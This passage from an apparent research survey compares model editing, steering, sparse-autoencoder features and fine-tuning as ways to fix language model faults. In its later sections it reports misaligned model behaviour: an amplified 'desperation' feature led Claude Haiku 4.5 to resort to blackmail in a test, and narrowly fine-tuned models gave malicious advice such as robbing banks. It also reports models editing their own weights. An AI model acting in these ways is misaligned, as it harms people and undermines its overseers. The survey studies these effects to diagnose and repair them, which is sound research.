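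They suggest that a change at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream, so the layer that supplies a fact in the intact model may not be the best place to change it. This weakens the claim that understanding guides the edit, but does not refute it. Tracing helped show that the end of the subject's name matters, and edits work better there than at other tokens. The analysis therefore informed the design of the editing method, but it helped very little in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. A successful edit is also poor evidence for the theory of how facts are stored that motivated it.

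Analysis may help more if it starts from edits that have already been made. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared successful edits with failed ones. In the successful ones, attention blocks in the middle and late layers promoted the new answer, and attention and feed-forward blocks together suppressed the old one. They used this finding to build a steering method that edits facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B without changing the weights.

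### What follows from a fact, and what contradicts it

A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would conclude that it was in France and no longer in Seattle. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and weight edits often fail to produce them. ROME and MEMIT also store a fact in only one direction, so a developer has to edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which edited models often gave wrong answers to questions that combine several facts.

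Liu and colleagues then set an easier test. They applied nine methods descended from ROME, including MEMIT, to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, making 2,000 edits on each of four datasets. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After the edit, they asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where any answer except English is correct.

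On the CounterFact questions, the edited Llama 3 gave the new answer to the ordinary prompt 96–98% of the time and to the negated prompt 67–77% of the time. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the rate for negated prompts was 83–89%. Editing the model with the negated sentence, "is not English", also made it answer "English" when asked what her language is. On Wiki-Counterfact, the rate for negated prompts was only 4–8%, so the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. Some of the errors may also reflect how badly these models handle "is not" before any edit, so the error rates should be compared with how often an unedited model completes the negated sentence with the old answer.

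In a second test, the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits on the CounterFact questions, Qwen2.5 7B produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the statement true only 37.3% of the time. On ZsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%.

Liu and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial attacks, which find a meaningless shortcut to a chosen output. The method optimizes only for producing "English" and has no examples of when not to produce it. The architecture makes this worse because a token's activation cannot depend on later tokens. In these sentences, the activation at the end of "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so the edit inserts the same vector in both cases and later layers have to account for the difference. However, fine-tuning on a single question and answer also lacks negative examples, and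 Liu and colleagues did not run these tests on it.

### Tests that flattered the methods

The near-perfect scores in earlier papers also depended on how researchers ran the tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, then edited each model to correct the ones it had answered wrong. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the errors, compared with a success rate of about 96% under the usual tests.

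The harder questions explained little of the gap. One cause was teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier words of an answer while it predicts the next one. When the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" even if it would have written another name. Researchers also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid anything the model would have written after that. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B stop by itself, without task instructions, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and fine-tuning's fell from 100% to 20.2%. With instructions, ROME succeeded 55.6% of the time and fine-tuning 52.8%.

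The 38.5% average understates ROME's success rate because it includes two methods that store edits in added memory modules, which scored 1.2% and 21.6%. Under realistic conditions, single ROME edits fixed 58.5% of the errors, about as many as one round of fine-tuning, which fixed 61.1%. Single edits also did little damage to unrelated answers.

### Many edits in one model

A developer who maintains a model will want to correct more than one fact, but edits interfere with each other for the reason shown in the two-dimensional example. If a second edit uses the key (0.8, 0.6), it also changes the value returned for the first key, (1, 0), by 80% as much, so the first key no longer returns the value the developer set. Small shifts in the values returned for unrelated keys also add up over many edits.

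In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made up to 2,000 MEMIT edits in a row to GPT-J. Answers about neighboring subjects got steadily worse, as they had with ROME. Both methods caused gradual forgetting and then a sudden collapse, although MEMIT's gradual phase lasted much longer. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly under realistic testing, while fine-tuning averaged 40.5% over three models. MEMIT did best when all the edits were made in a single batch, but no method they tried in batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits.

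AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, is the best-known repair. It projects the weight change so that the keys the developer wants to protect keep exactly their old outputs. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the developer wants to protect the key (0.8, 0.6) while changing the output for (1, 0) to (0, 1). The change must act only along (0.6, −0.8), the direction at right angles to the protected key, and must be larger to have its full effect on (1, 0). The protected key keeps its old output, but (0, 1), which the plain edit did not affect, now returns about (1.33, −0.33). A real matrix has thousands of dimensions and usually more room to avoid such damage, though protecting more keys reduces that room.

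In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEdit worked well on one model but failed on two others. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit got 64.5% of them right, compared with 26.2% for MEMIT. The model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 57.3 to 54.7 with AlphaEdit and to 25.7 with MEMIT. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's success rate reached 94.3%. With Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, however, AlphaEdit got only about 3% of the ZsRE edits right, and the general scores fell from 45 and 59 to around 16.

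### Fine-tuning with a better setup

That comparison was part of a larger argument that Yang presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Yang and colleagues contend that fine-tuning had looked weak because researchers had run it in an unusual way. To imitate corrections that arrive one by one, those researchers trained the model on each fact until it was memorized, then moved to the next and never went back. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, making many passes, or epochs, through the whole dataset and adjusting the model only slightly on each example.

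The order of training matters because later facts can overwrite earlier ones. With many passes over the facts, training can repair one that another edit has disturbed. Yang and colleagues changed only the order, still training on one example at a time. On ZsRE, this raised the success rate of a standard fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7% with Llama 3, from 41.1% to 100% with Mistral and from 58.7% to 99.8% with Qwen. Two other variants stayed near zero. One learned only from the last token of each answer, and the other allowed too few weights to change.

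Llama 3's general score was still only 39.3, compared with 57.3 before editing. An update computed from one example reflects that example's quirks. Averaging the updates over a mini-batch of examples cancels some of these quirks. This restored much of the lost ability but slightly reduced success on paraphrases.

The researchers then looked for the best place to train. In Llama 3 they fine-tuned each of 160 locations separately, with five choices of module in each of 32 layers. The model could learn the new facts through training at almost any of them, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that many layers can be edited successfully. But the locations differed in how well the edits carried over to paraphrases and how much general ability the model lost. Training all the weights, or several layers together, did badly enough that the team dropped it. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains one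 matrix in layer 22 of Llama 3, one in layer 6 of Qwen, and the whole of layer 23 in Mistral.

With 3,000 edits, LocFT-BF got about 99% or more right in all nine combinations of model and dataset, on average 33.7 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. The edited models' general scores stayed within about 3.4 points of the unedited models'. With 100,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 and Qwen, LocFT-BF kept near-perfect success and preserved general ability, while two leading competing methods deteriorated sharply after 20,000. With 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, its success rate was about 99%, and the model's general score fell only from 64.8 to 63.9.

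This is strong evidence for behavioral training confined to a small part of the network. Where to train still matters, but the researchers found a good place by trial and error, scoring the outputs without analyzing what any layer does. Earlier interpretability work had suggested which matrices to try, and its top candidate proved the most dependable.

The evidence has gaps. Success on paraphrases was 83% in the smallest model but 68% in the 72-billion-parameter one, and it also declined as the number of edits grew. Yang and colleagues trained on only one wording of each fact and suggest using several. More importantly, they replaced the usual test of locality with general benchmarks, which they consider more rigorous. Those benchmarks would reveal a broken model, but they might miss edits that also changed related facts, for example by moving every tower in Seattle to Paris. Such damage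 to neighboring facts was the main fault that Meng and colleagues had found in fine-tuning, and the new results don't rule it out. Breadth-first training also works best when the developer has many corrections to train on together, though Yang and colleagues argue that real corrections seldom arrive strictly one by one.

### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new purpose, so an edit also has to withstand training on unrelated material. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited several models with MEMIT and AlphaEdit and then trained them on 170,000 commonsense questions. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA (which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them), and a variant of LoRA.

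Most edits to GPT-J survived fine-tuning. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE, full fine-tuning lowered the edit success rate from 99.3% to 99.0%, and LoRA lowered it to 84.7%. In Llama 2, after the same number of edits, full fine-tuning lowered the rate from 93.2% to 24.4%, and LoRA lowered it to 50.5%. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. When an edit failed, the model did not always revert to the old fact. For example, one edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model gave London.

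When Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers of Llama 2, success on 1,000 CounterFact edits still fell from 100% to 60.3%. An edit seems to depend on how the rest of the network responds to it, which later training can change. The paper gives two conflicting figures for training all the layers in what appears to be the same setting, 90.6% and 56.9%, so it is unclear whether sparing the edited layers helped or hurt.

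These experiments show that edits can be fragile, but not that they are more fragile than trained behavior. Testing that would require fine-tuning one copy of a model on a set of facts, editing the same facts into another copy, and putting both through the same later training. Fragility can be useful when a developer wants to remove a malicious edit. Weight edits also have an advantage for auditing, because the simple structure of a ROME update can reveal which layer someone edited and what kind of fact they changed, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes.

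### From facts to dispositions

The faults that worry developers most are dispositions, such as flattery or deception. ROME needs a phrase to attach the new answer to. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgments, uses the last token of the words describing an action, and edits a software library's default layer without causal tracing. Attaching the edit to a phrase suits a verdict on a particular act, but flattery has no such phrase, because a model can flatter someone about an essay, a business plan or a haircut. An editing method would need a key that all those situations share and that deserved praise lacks. Experiments on facts cannot show whether a network contains such a key, although the refusal direction suggests that some dispositions are compact enough to have one.

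A good edit to a disposition also differs from a good edit to a fact. An edit about the Space Needle should change only what the model says about the Space Needle, but an edit against flattery should also work in situations the developer never thought of. Some of the overlap that causes leakage between facts could therefore help when editing dispositions. The collapse after 1,000 edits matters only if removing a disposition takes many separate edits.

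Fine-tuning's 99% success rate is also an unreliable guide to how well training would fix behavior such as flattery. Each fact came with an exact answer to train on, while a developer training against flattery depends on graders to recognize it. Rewards can also favor the wrong thing, which is how OpenAI's goblins arose. The need for negative examples carries over most directly. A model that has stopped praising bad essays should still praise good ones, and a test that contains only bad essays would not show whether it does.

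## Experiments that compare steering with prompting and training

A developer who wants a model to flatter less may be able to find a direction in which its activations move whenever it flatters, then steer them the opposite way. This works only if the model represents flattery along that direction and later layers use that representation, so that steering changes what the model writes. A successful probe supports only the first of these conditions. Even when steering works, it may be no better than adding a sentence to the system prompt or fine-tuning for a few hours, so prompting and fine-tuning are the natural baselines.

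### Making a steering vector

The usual steering vector is a difference of two averages, where h₊ stands for activations on texts that show a behavior and h₋ for activations on texts that show its opposite:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

The weights of a linear probe can also serve as the steering vector. The probe computes σ(w·h + b), the estimated probability that the property is present, where w is the weights and h is the activation. The weights usually point in a different direction from the shift in activations between the two groups, because the probe is trained to tell the groups apart, not to describe the shift. Suppose that flattery shifts a two-dimensional activation by (2, 1), and that activations otherwise vary independently, with a variance of 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. For normally distributed activations, the best linear probe divides each part of the shift by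 its variance, which gives (0.5, 1). Flattery moves the first dimension more, but the probe relies mainly on the second because it has less noise. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.8, so steering along the probe's weights moves the activation in a different direction than flattery does.

SAE features raise the same issue, since an SAE has one set of weights that detects a feature and another that writes it back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer with the second set, the columns of the matrix D. They change the feature's activity from its current value a to a chosen value α, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

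h′ = h + (α − a)d

where d is the feature's column. The push is therefore weaker where the feature is already active.

Because no formula gives the right steering strength, researchers generate text at several strengths and keep the one that scores best. Weak steering may do nothing, partly because the next layer cancels some of it, as Patrawala and colleagues found, and very strong steering garbles the text. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature, with 20 instructions at each strength. They used some of the instructions to choose the strength and reported the score on the others, because the best of 20 scores is high partly by luck.

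### AxBench and the prompting baseline

Wu and colleagues set up the best-known contest between these methods in 2025 with a benchmark called AxBench. A method receives a concept, such as baseball, and has to make a Gemma 2 model work it into answers to ordinary instructions, such as "Write a poem". Another language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency (F), for following the instruction (I) and for including the concept (C). AxBench combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

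score = 3 / (1/F + 1/I + 1/C)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although the ordinary average is 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by producing a good poem that doesn't mention baseball, or by repeating "baseball" instead of producing a poem.

Prompting worked best, using instructions written by a second language model that told Gemma to include the concept. Fine-tuning came next, while SAE features did worse than much simpler methods. AxBench also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text, and the difference of means was among the best. The same vector steered poorly, which shows that a vector can detect a concept well without being good at making the model produce it.

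The prompting baseline is fair for someone choosing a repair, since nearly every deployed model has been trained to follow instructions, though Jørgensen and Hansen point out that it can seem unfair because Gemma had that training. AxBench does not measure whether a change persists, which matters to developers because an instruction may work only in the product that includes it, as OpenAI's instruction against goblins did. It also tests whether models can add a topic, whereas most repairs have to remove a habit. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention baseball, but it has to identify flattery in its own output before it can follow an instruction not to flatter.

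### Choosing the feature

The low scores for SAEs came partly from poor labels. AxBench used features with published labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. After filtering features by an estimate of how strongly each one affects the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

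With labels from several of the forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in the original benchmark, but prompting still worked better. The features still steered well when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering them by their effect on the output, so features picked only for detecting a topic could usually make the model write about it too.

The LoRA and SAE scores are not fully comparable, because the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, while the SAE scores come from concepts chosen because some feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier. Easier concepts can't fully explain the features' improvement, because the features closed most of their gap with prompting on the score for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage"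 to a model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

Labels can also mislead when they look right. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that both respond to text about the color green and promote the word "green". Asked for the color of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing the first feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature feeds later features for numerical color codes. When the researchers asked for green's code, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

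To see how often this matters, the team put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to steer. On the team's scale, a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most, which is how researchers usually interpret features. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The team tested only ten groups and chose them to be confusing, so a typical feature may be easier to judge. But a developer looking for the cause of a fault will often have to choose between similar features. In one of Anthropic's audits, several features seemed to represent desperation, but only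 one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when amplified. That feature connected to others about acting on desperation, while the rest connected to features about discussing it.

### Vectors that come from training

Researchers can also learn the steering vector by gradient descent, adjusting its entries until the model produces the desired outputs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares such vectors with LoRA on tasks where the training data imply a conclusion without stating it and the test checks whether the model has drawn it. On most of the tasks, adding a single vector did as well as LoRA or better. The exceptions were backdoor tasks, where the model should behave differently only when a trigger appears. On these, the vectors did well on validation data but worse than the original model on the test. The same vector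 is added whether or not the trigger is present, so one would expect this method to struggle with conditional behavior. Fixing flattery also requires conditional behavior, because the model should still give praise when it is deserved.

The post *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* moves the same idea from activations to weights. Its method fine-tunes one copy of a model on a small, narrow set of examples of a behavior and another copy on examples of the opposite. A system prompt that asks for the trait, or for its opposite, produces the examples, and the researchers then strip out the prompt before training. If θ₀ is the original model and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two copies, the direction is

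(θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

The subtraction roughly cancels anything that both rounds of training taught, such as the format of the questions. Adding a multiple of this difference to the weights can change traits such as flattery, and the effect often generalizes further than that of activation steering. The method uses no analysis of the network, so it counts here as behavioral training, with subtraction to remove some side effects. However, the difference changes every trained weight, which makes it much harder to inspect than one direction at one layer.

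### Detecting a concept without controlling it

SAEs have also had trouble with detection, which should be the easier task. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on using them to recognize harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes on the activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests absent from their training data. A probe limited to a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also worked on similar new requests, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, and the team then gave SAEs a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues (cited in Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*) likewise found that SAE probes do not consistently beat simple ones.

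In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use what probes find in a model's activations to correct its mistakes in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They used 400 short cases, of which physicians judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards and missed 79. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

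Basu and colleagues tried four ways of turning such knowledge into better answers. They tested three on Qwen and the fourth on Steerling-8B, a model built with an internal layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts that users can adjust. The table shows the main results. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
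|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, top 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

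Steering with Steerling's concepts did no better than disturbing the model at random. Almost all its concept activations were close to zero, so the labelled layer apparently contributed little to the answer. In Qwen, the vectors at layers 22 and 23 helped only at high strength. At strength 5, the layer 23 vector corrected ten more cases than it spoiled, while a random vector spoiled six more than it corrected, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at strength 10. The best setting still left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

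Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen knows and what it does. They subtract the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen flagged from the probe's score of 98.2%, but that score measures how well the probe ranks pairs of cases, not the share of hazards it finds. The 45.1% also depends on a keyword search that looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and could miss "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised Qwen's rate to 72.9%, or about 40 more hazards. Roughly half of the apparent misses may therefore have been urgent advice in different words, which would leave fewer real mistakes to fix. The corrections are also harder to interpret, since some may only have changed the wording.

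The probe's score is weaker evidence than it seems that Qwen detected the hazards. The physician wrote most of the hazardous cases, while most of the benign ones were real patients' messages, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of 83%. The actual probe did much more than that, because a score of 98.2% means it misranked at most about 6% of the pairs of hazardous and benign cases from the same source. But the probe reached 95.4% even at the third of 28 layers, so much of the signal may lie in the words of the message, and the probe itself may have learned to judge hazards from them. A text classifier trained on the same labels, without access to Qwen, would show how much the activations add.

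The steering tests also used a different direction from the one the probe read. The probe separates hazardous cases from benign ones, while the layer 23 steering vector is the average activation for hazards that Qwen caught minus the average for those it missed. The vector's cosine with the hazard direction is only 0.50, so a push of 10 along the vector moves the activation by 5 along the hazard direction. Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so it might do worse on new patients. The table covers only hazards, and a vector that makes Qwen flag more of them could also make it flag more benign cases.

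The SAE result is the weakest of the four. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE only on the 400 cases, and its activations were barely sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active on each token. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards that the model had caught. This changed no answers, and neither did doubling those levels or setting random features. They suggest that later layers compensated, but the changes may also have been too small to affect any answer. Because no setting had any effect, the test provides little evidence about whether setting the right features to the right strength would help.

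The experiment did not include a fine-tuned model, so the results do not show that training would have done better. Basu and colleagues think it might, and also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a human. That use depends only on the claim about representation, which is better supported.

### Filtering a weight change through SAE features

Lei and colleagues compared how useful an SAE is for choosing where to edit a model and for choosing what to change. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems and subtracted the original weights to get a weight change ΔW for each layer. To find layers specialized in number theory, they divided each SAE feature's average activity on number theory by its average activity on other subjects, then scored each layer by its highest ratio. Fourteen of the 34 layers scored at least 4.

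The first method applied the full ΔW to only those 14 layers. The second projected ΔW onto the number theory features before applying it to the same layers, so that the edit would contain only what the SAE linked to number theory. The projection kept 2–3.5% of ΔW's size. The model with the projected edit solved 33.9% of the number theory problems, compared with 29.6% for the original, but this gain was not statistically significant. The full ΔW raised the score to 39.4% and significantly improved four other areas of math without significantly harming any.

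Lei and colleagues attribute the 97% loss to a mismatch in geometry, because SAE directions describe activations while ΔW describes how computations change. A simpler explanation may be that the filter is very narrow. The projections they report have rank 3, so the filtered change in each layer can write along at most three directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional activation space. Three random directions would keep about √(3/2560), or 3.4%, of the size of a typical change, so they would also lose about 97%, whatever the geometry of SAE features. The result still counts against the method, because a developer would hope that the features linked to number theory capture far more of a number theory update than random directions do.

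The evidence that the SAE helped choose the layers is encouraging but fragile. Adding ΔW to all 34 layers gave only 30.0%, but this fine-tuning run is a weak baseline because it gained less than half a point on its own subject, and research on factual edits shows how much the training setup can matter. The result was also sensitive to the cutoff for choosing layers. Raising it from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers, and the gain was no longer significant. A block of 11 middle layers that the researchers picked by hand, without the SAE, gave a significant gain, though a smaller one than the layers chosen with the SAE. The paper's main comparison of layer choices doesn't include a random set of 14 layers, which would be the cleanest test. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely helps to choose a layer for a single fact, so a method that reliably chose layers for a whole subject would be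 an advance.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a looping model

An AI model made the most successful edit so far. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at math without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test roughly tripled.

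Small reasoning models tend to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and Qwen's own documentation includes a warning about it. Astra's edit reduced this repetition but did not teach the model any math. According to the experiment's records, reproduced in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026), 93.0% of the original model's answers on MATH-500 ran into the length limit, compared with 33.1% after the edit. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra could not meaningfully improve the math scores.

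Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model and subtracted the average activations to get a loop direction u of length 1, which is the standard recipe for a steering vector. It then edited the matrices through which the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. Each column w of such a matrix is the vector that one neuron adds when it is active, and Astra replaced it with

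w′ = w − α(u·w)u

At α = 1, this is the permanent ablation described earlier, since w′·u = 0. At α = 6, it reverses the effect, so a neuron that used to add 1 along u now adds −5.

Astra tested these choices on practice problems. The original model solved about 9% of them. Ablation in both layers raised this to 33%, and stronger edits at α = 2 and α = 3 raised it to 43% and 48%. Editing along a random direction raised it to only 12.5%, which shows that the gains came from editing along u and not from disturbing the model. The final version used α = 6 on only the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping, and solved 55%. The evidence here supports both the claim that the model's activations move along u when it loops and the claim that pushing against u stops many of the loops.

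Finding u took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours. Barry noticed that the slow part was a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. The edit to each layer is a rank-one change, ΔW = uvᵀ, which adds (v·h)u to the residual stream at a token with neuron activations h. A good v should push hard at looping tokens and hardly at all elsewhere. With δ as the smallest acceptable push and ε as the largest tolerable side effect, the problem is to

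minimize Σ|vⱼ|

subject to v·h ≤ −δ at looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε at productive ones

In practice no v meets every condition, so the program penalizes violations. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to zero, so the solution also selects a few neurons. Unlike a ROME edit, this edit is computed using examples of when it should not act. Each run took a solver about a minute. Barry's results match Astra's with one-eighth as many weights changed.

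| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K (word problems) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Barry's edit, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Barry's edit, direction from the model's own text | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

For the last row, Barry used a simple repetition detector to label the model's own output, so no language model helped to find the direction. This direction did nearly as well.

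Takehi and colleagues presented the result as a sign that language models will soon optimize networks' weights by reasoning about them. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, reply that it amounts to activation steering with clever synthetic data. The edit is a special case of steering that varies with context, because the push (v·h)u always points along u and its strength depends linearly on the current activations. Wang and colleagues improved on the edit by keeping u fixed and training v, which they call a sensing vector. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's real output. In Barry's tests the advantage was only a few points, perhaps because Barry chose v separately for each direction. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*,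 adds that Astra wrote Python programs to analyze Qwen's weights, whereas it read the weights of some much smaller networks directly. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a good human researcher could have done the same.

For the choice between editing and training, Astra's result matters more than how remarkable the work was, which is what these replies address. Astra diagnosed a fault, located a direction behind it, and made a small permanent edit that also helped on a different kind of task. Looping is a favorable case, though, because a program can detect it and it hid an ability the model already had. The prompt to Astra had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. Nobody has yet published a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model to stop looping, and Franzen notes that the experiment did not establish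 an advantage over training in speed, cost or effectiveness. A penalty on repeated words during text generation would be an even simpler baseline. Side effects also need closer study on text that should repeat itself, such as song lyrics or tables.

In the same month, Fan, He and colleagues (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. Without gradient descent, the model found an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. In another test, it received a copy of itself with one corrupted matrix. Using only math problems in text, it located the matrix and rewrote it without seeing the original values. The repair raised the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7% to 70%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. It is impressive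 that a repair based on text math problems generalized to images, but the researchers had confined the fault to one matrix. A disposition that a model picked up in training may be spread across many.

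## Experiments that use interpretability to guide training

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general, gives researchers a convenient example of a disposition that models pick up in training. Betley and colleagues named the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, while the original model's list began with freelance work.

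### How OpenAI found the features responsible

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what such training changes inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on wrong answers in eight fields, including health and personal finance, and others on insecure code. They gave each copy 44 test prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned a reasoning model. Because a reward carries little information, the researchers suspected that training drew on something the model already represented.

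They searched for it with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. For each feature i, they compared its average activity on the test prompts before and after the harmful training:

Δᵢ = mean(aᵢ after) − mean(aᵢ before)

They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that made it most misaligned while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering the misaligned copies away from these features reduced their misalignment, which is further evidence that the features play a causal role.

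The most powerful of the ten was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts for a chatbot to play a character who ignores the rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others represented sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Bad advice is more likely to come from a toxic or sarcastic character, so strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the new data, but this also strengthens the character's other habits.

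Later work supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering normal models with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed and compared them with random ones. This is better evidence that the persona is a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of an already misaligned model.

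### A diagnosis from features and a cure from training

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, and misalignment fell to about zero after 120 examples, 2% of the number that had caused it. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

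Interpretability provided the diagnosis, but ordinary training repaired the model without using the features. A developer who had noticed only the malicious answers could have tried training on the same examples.

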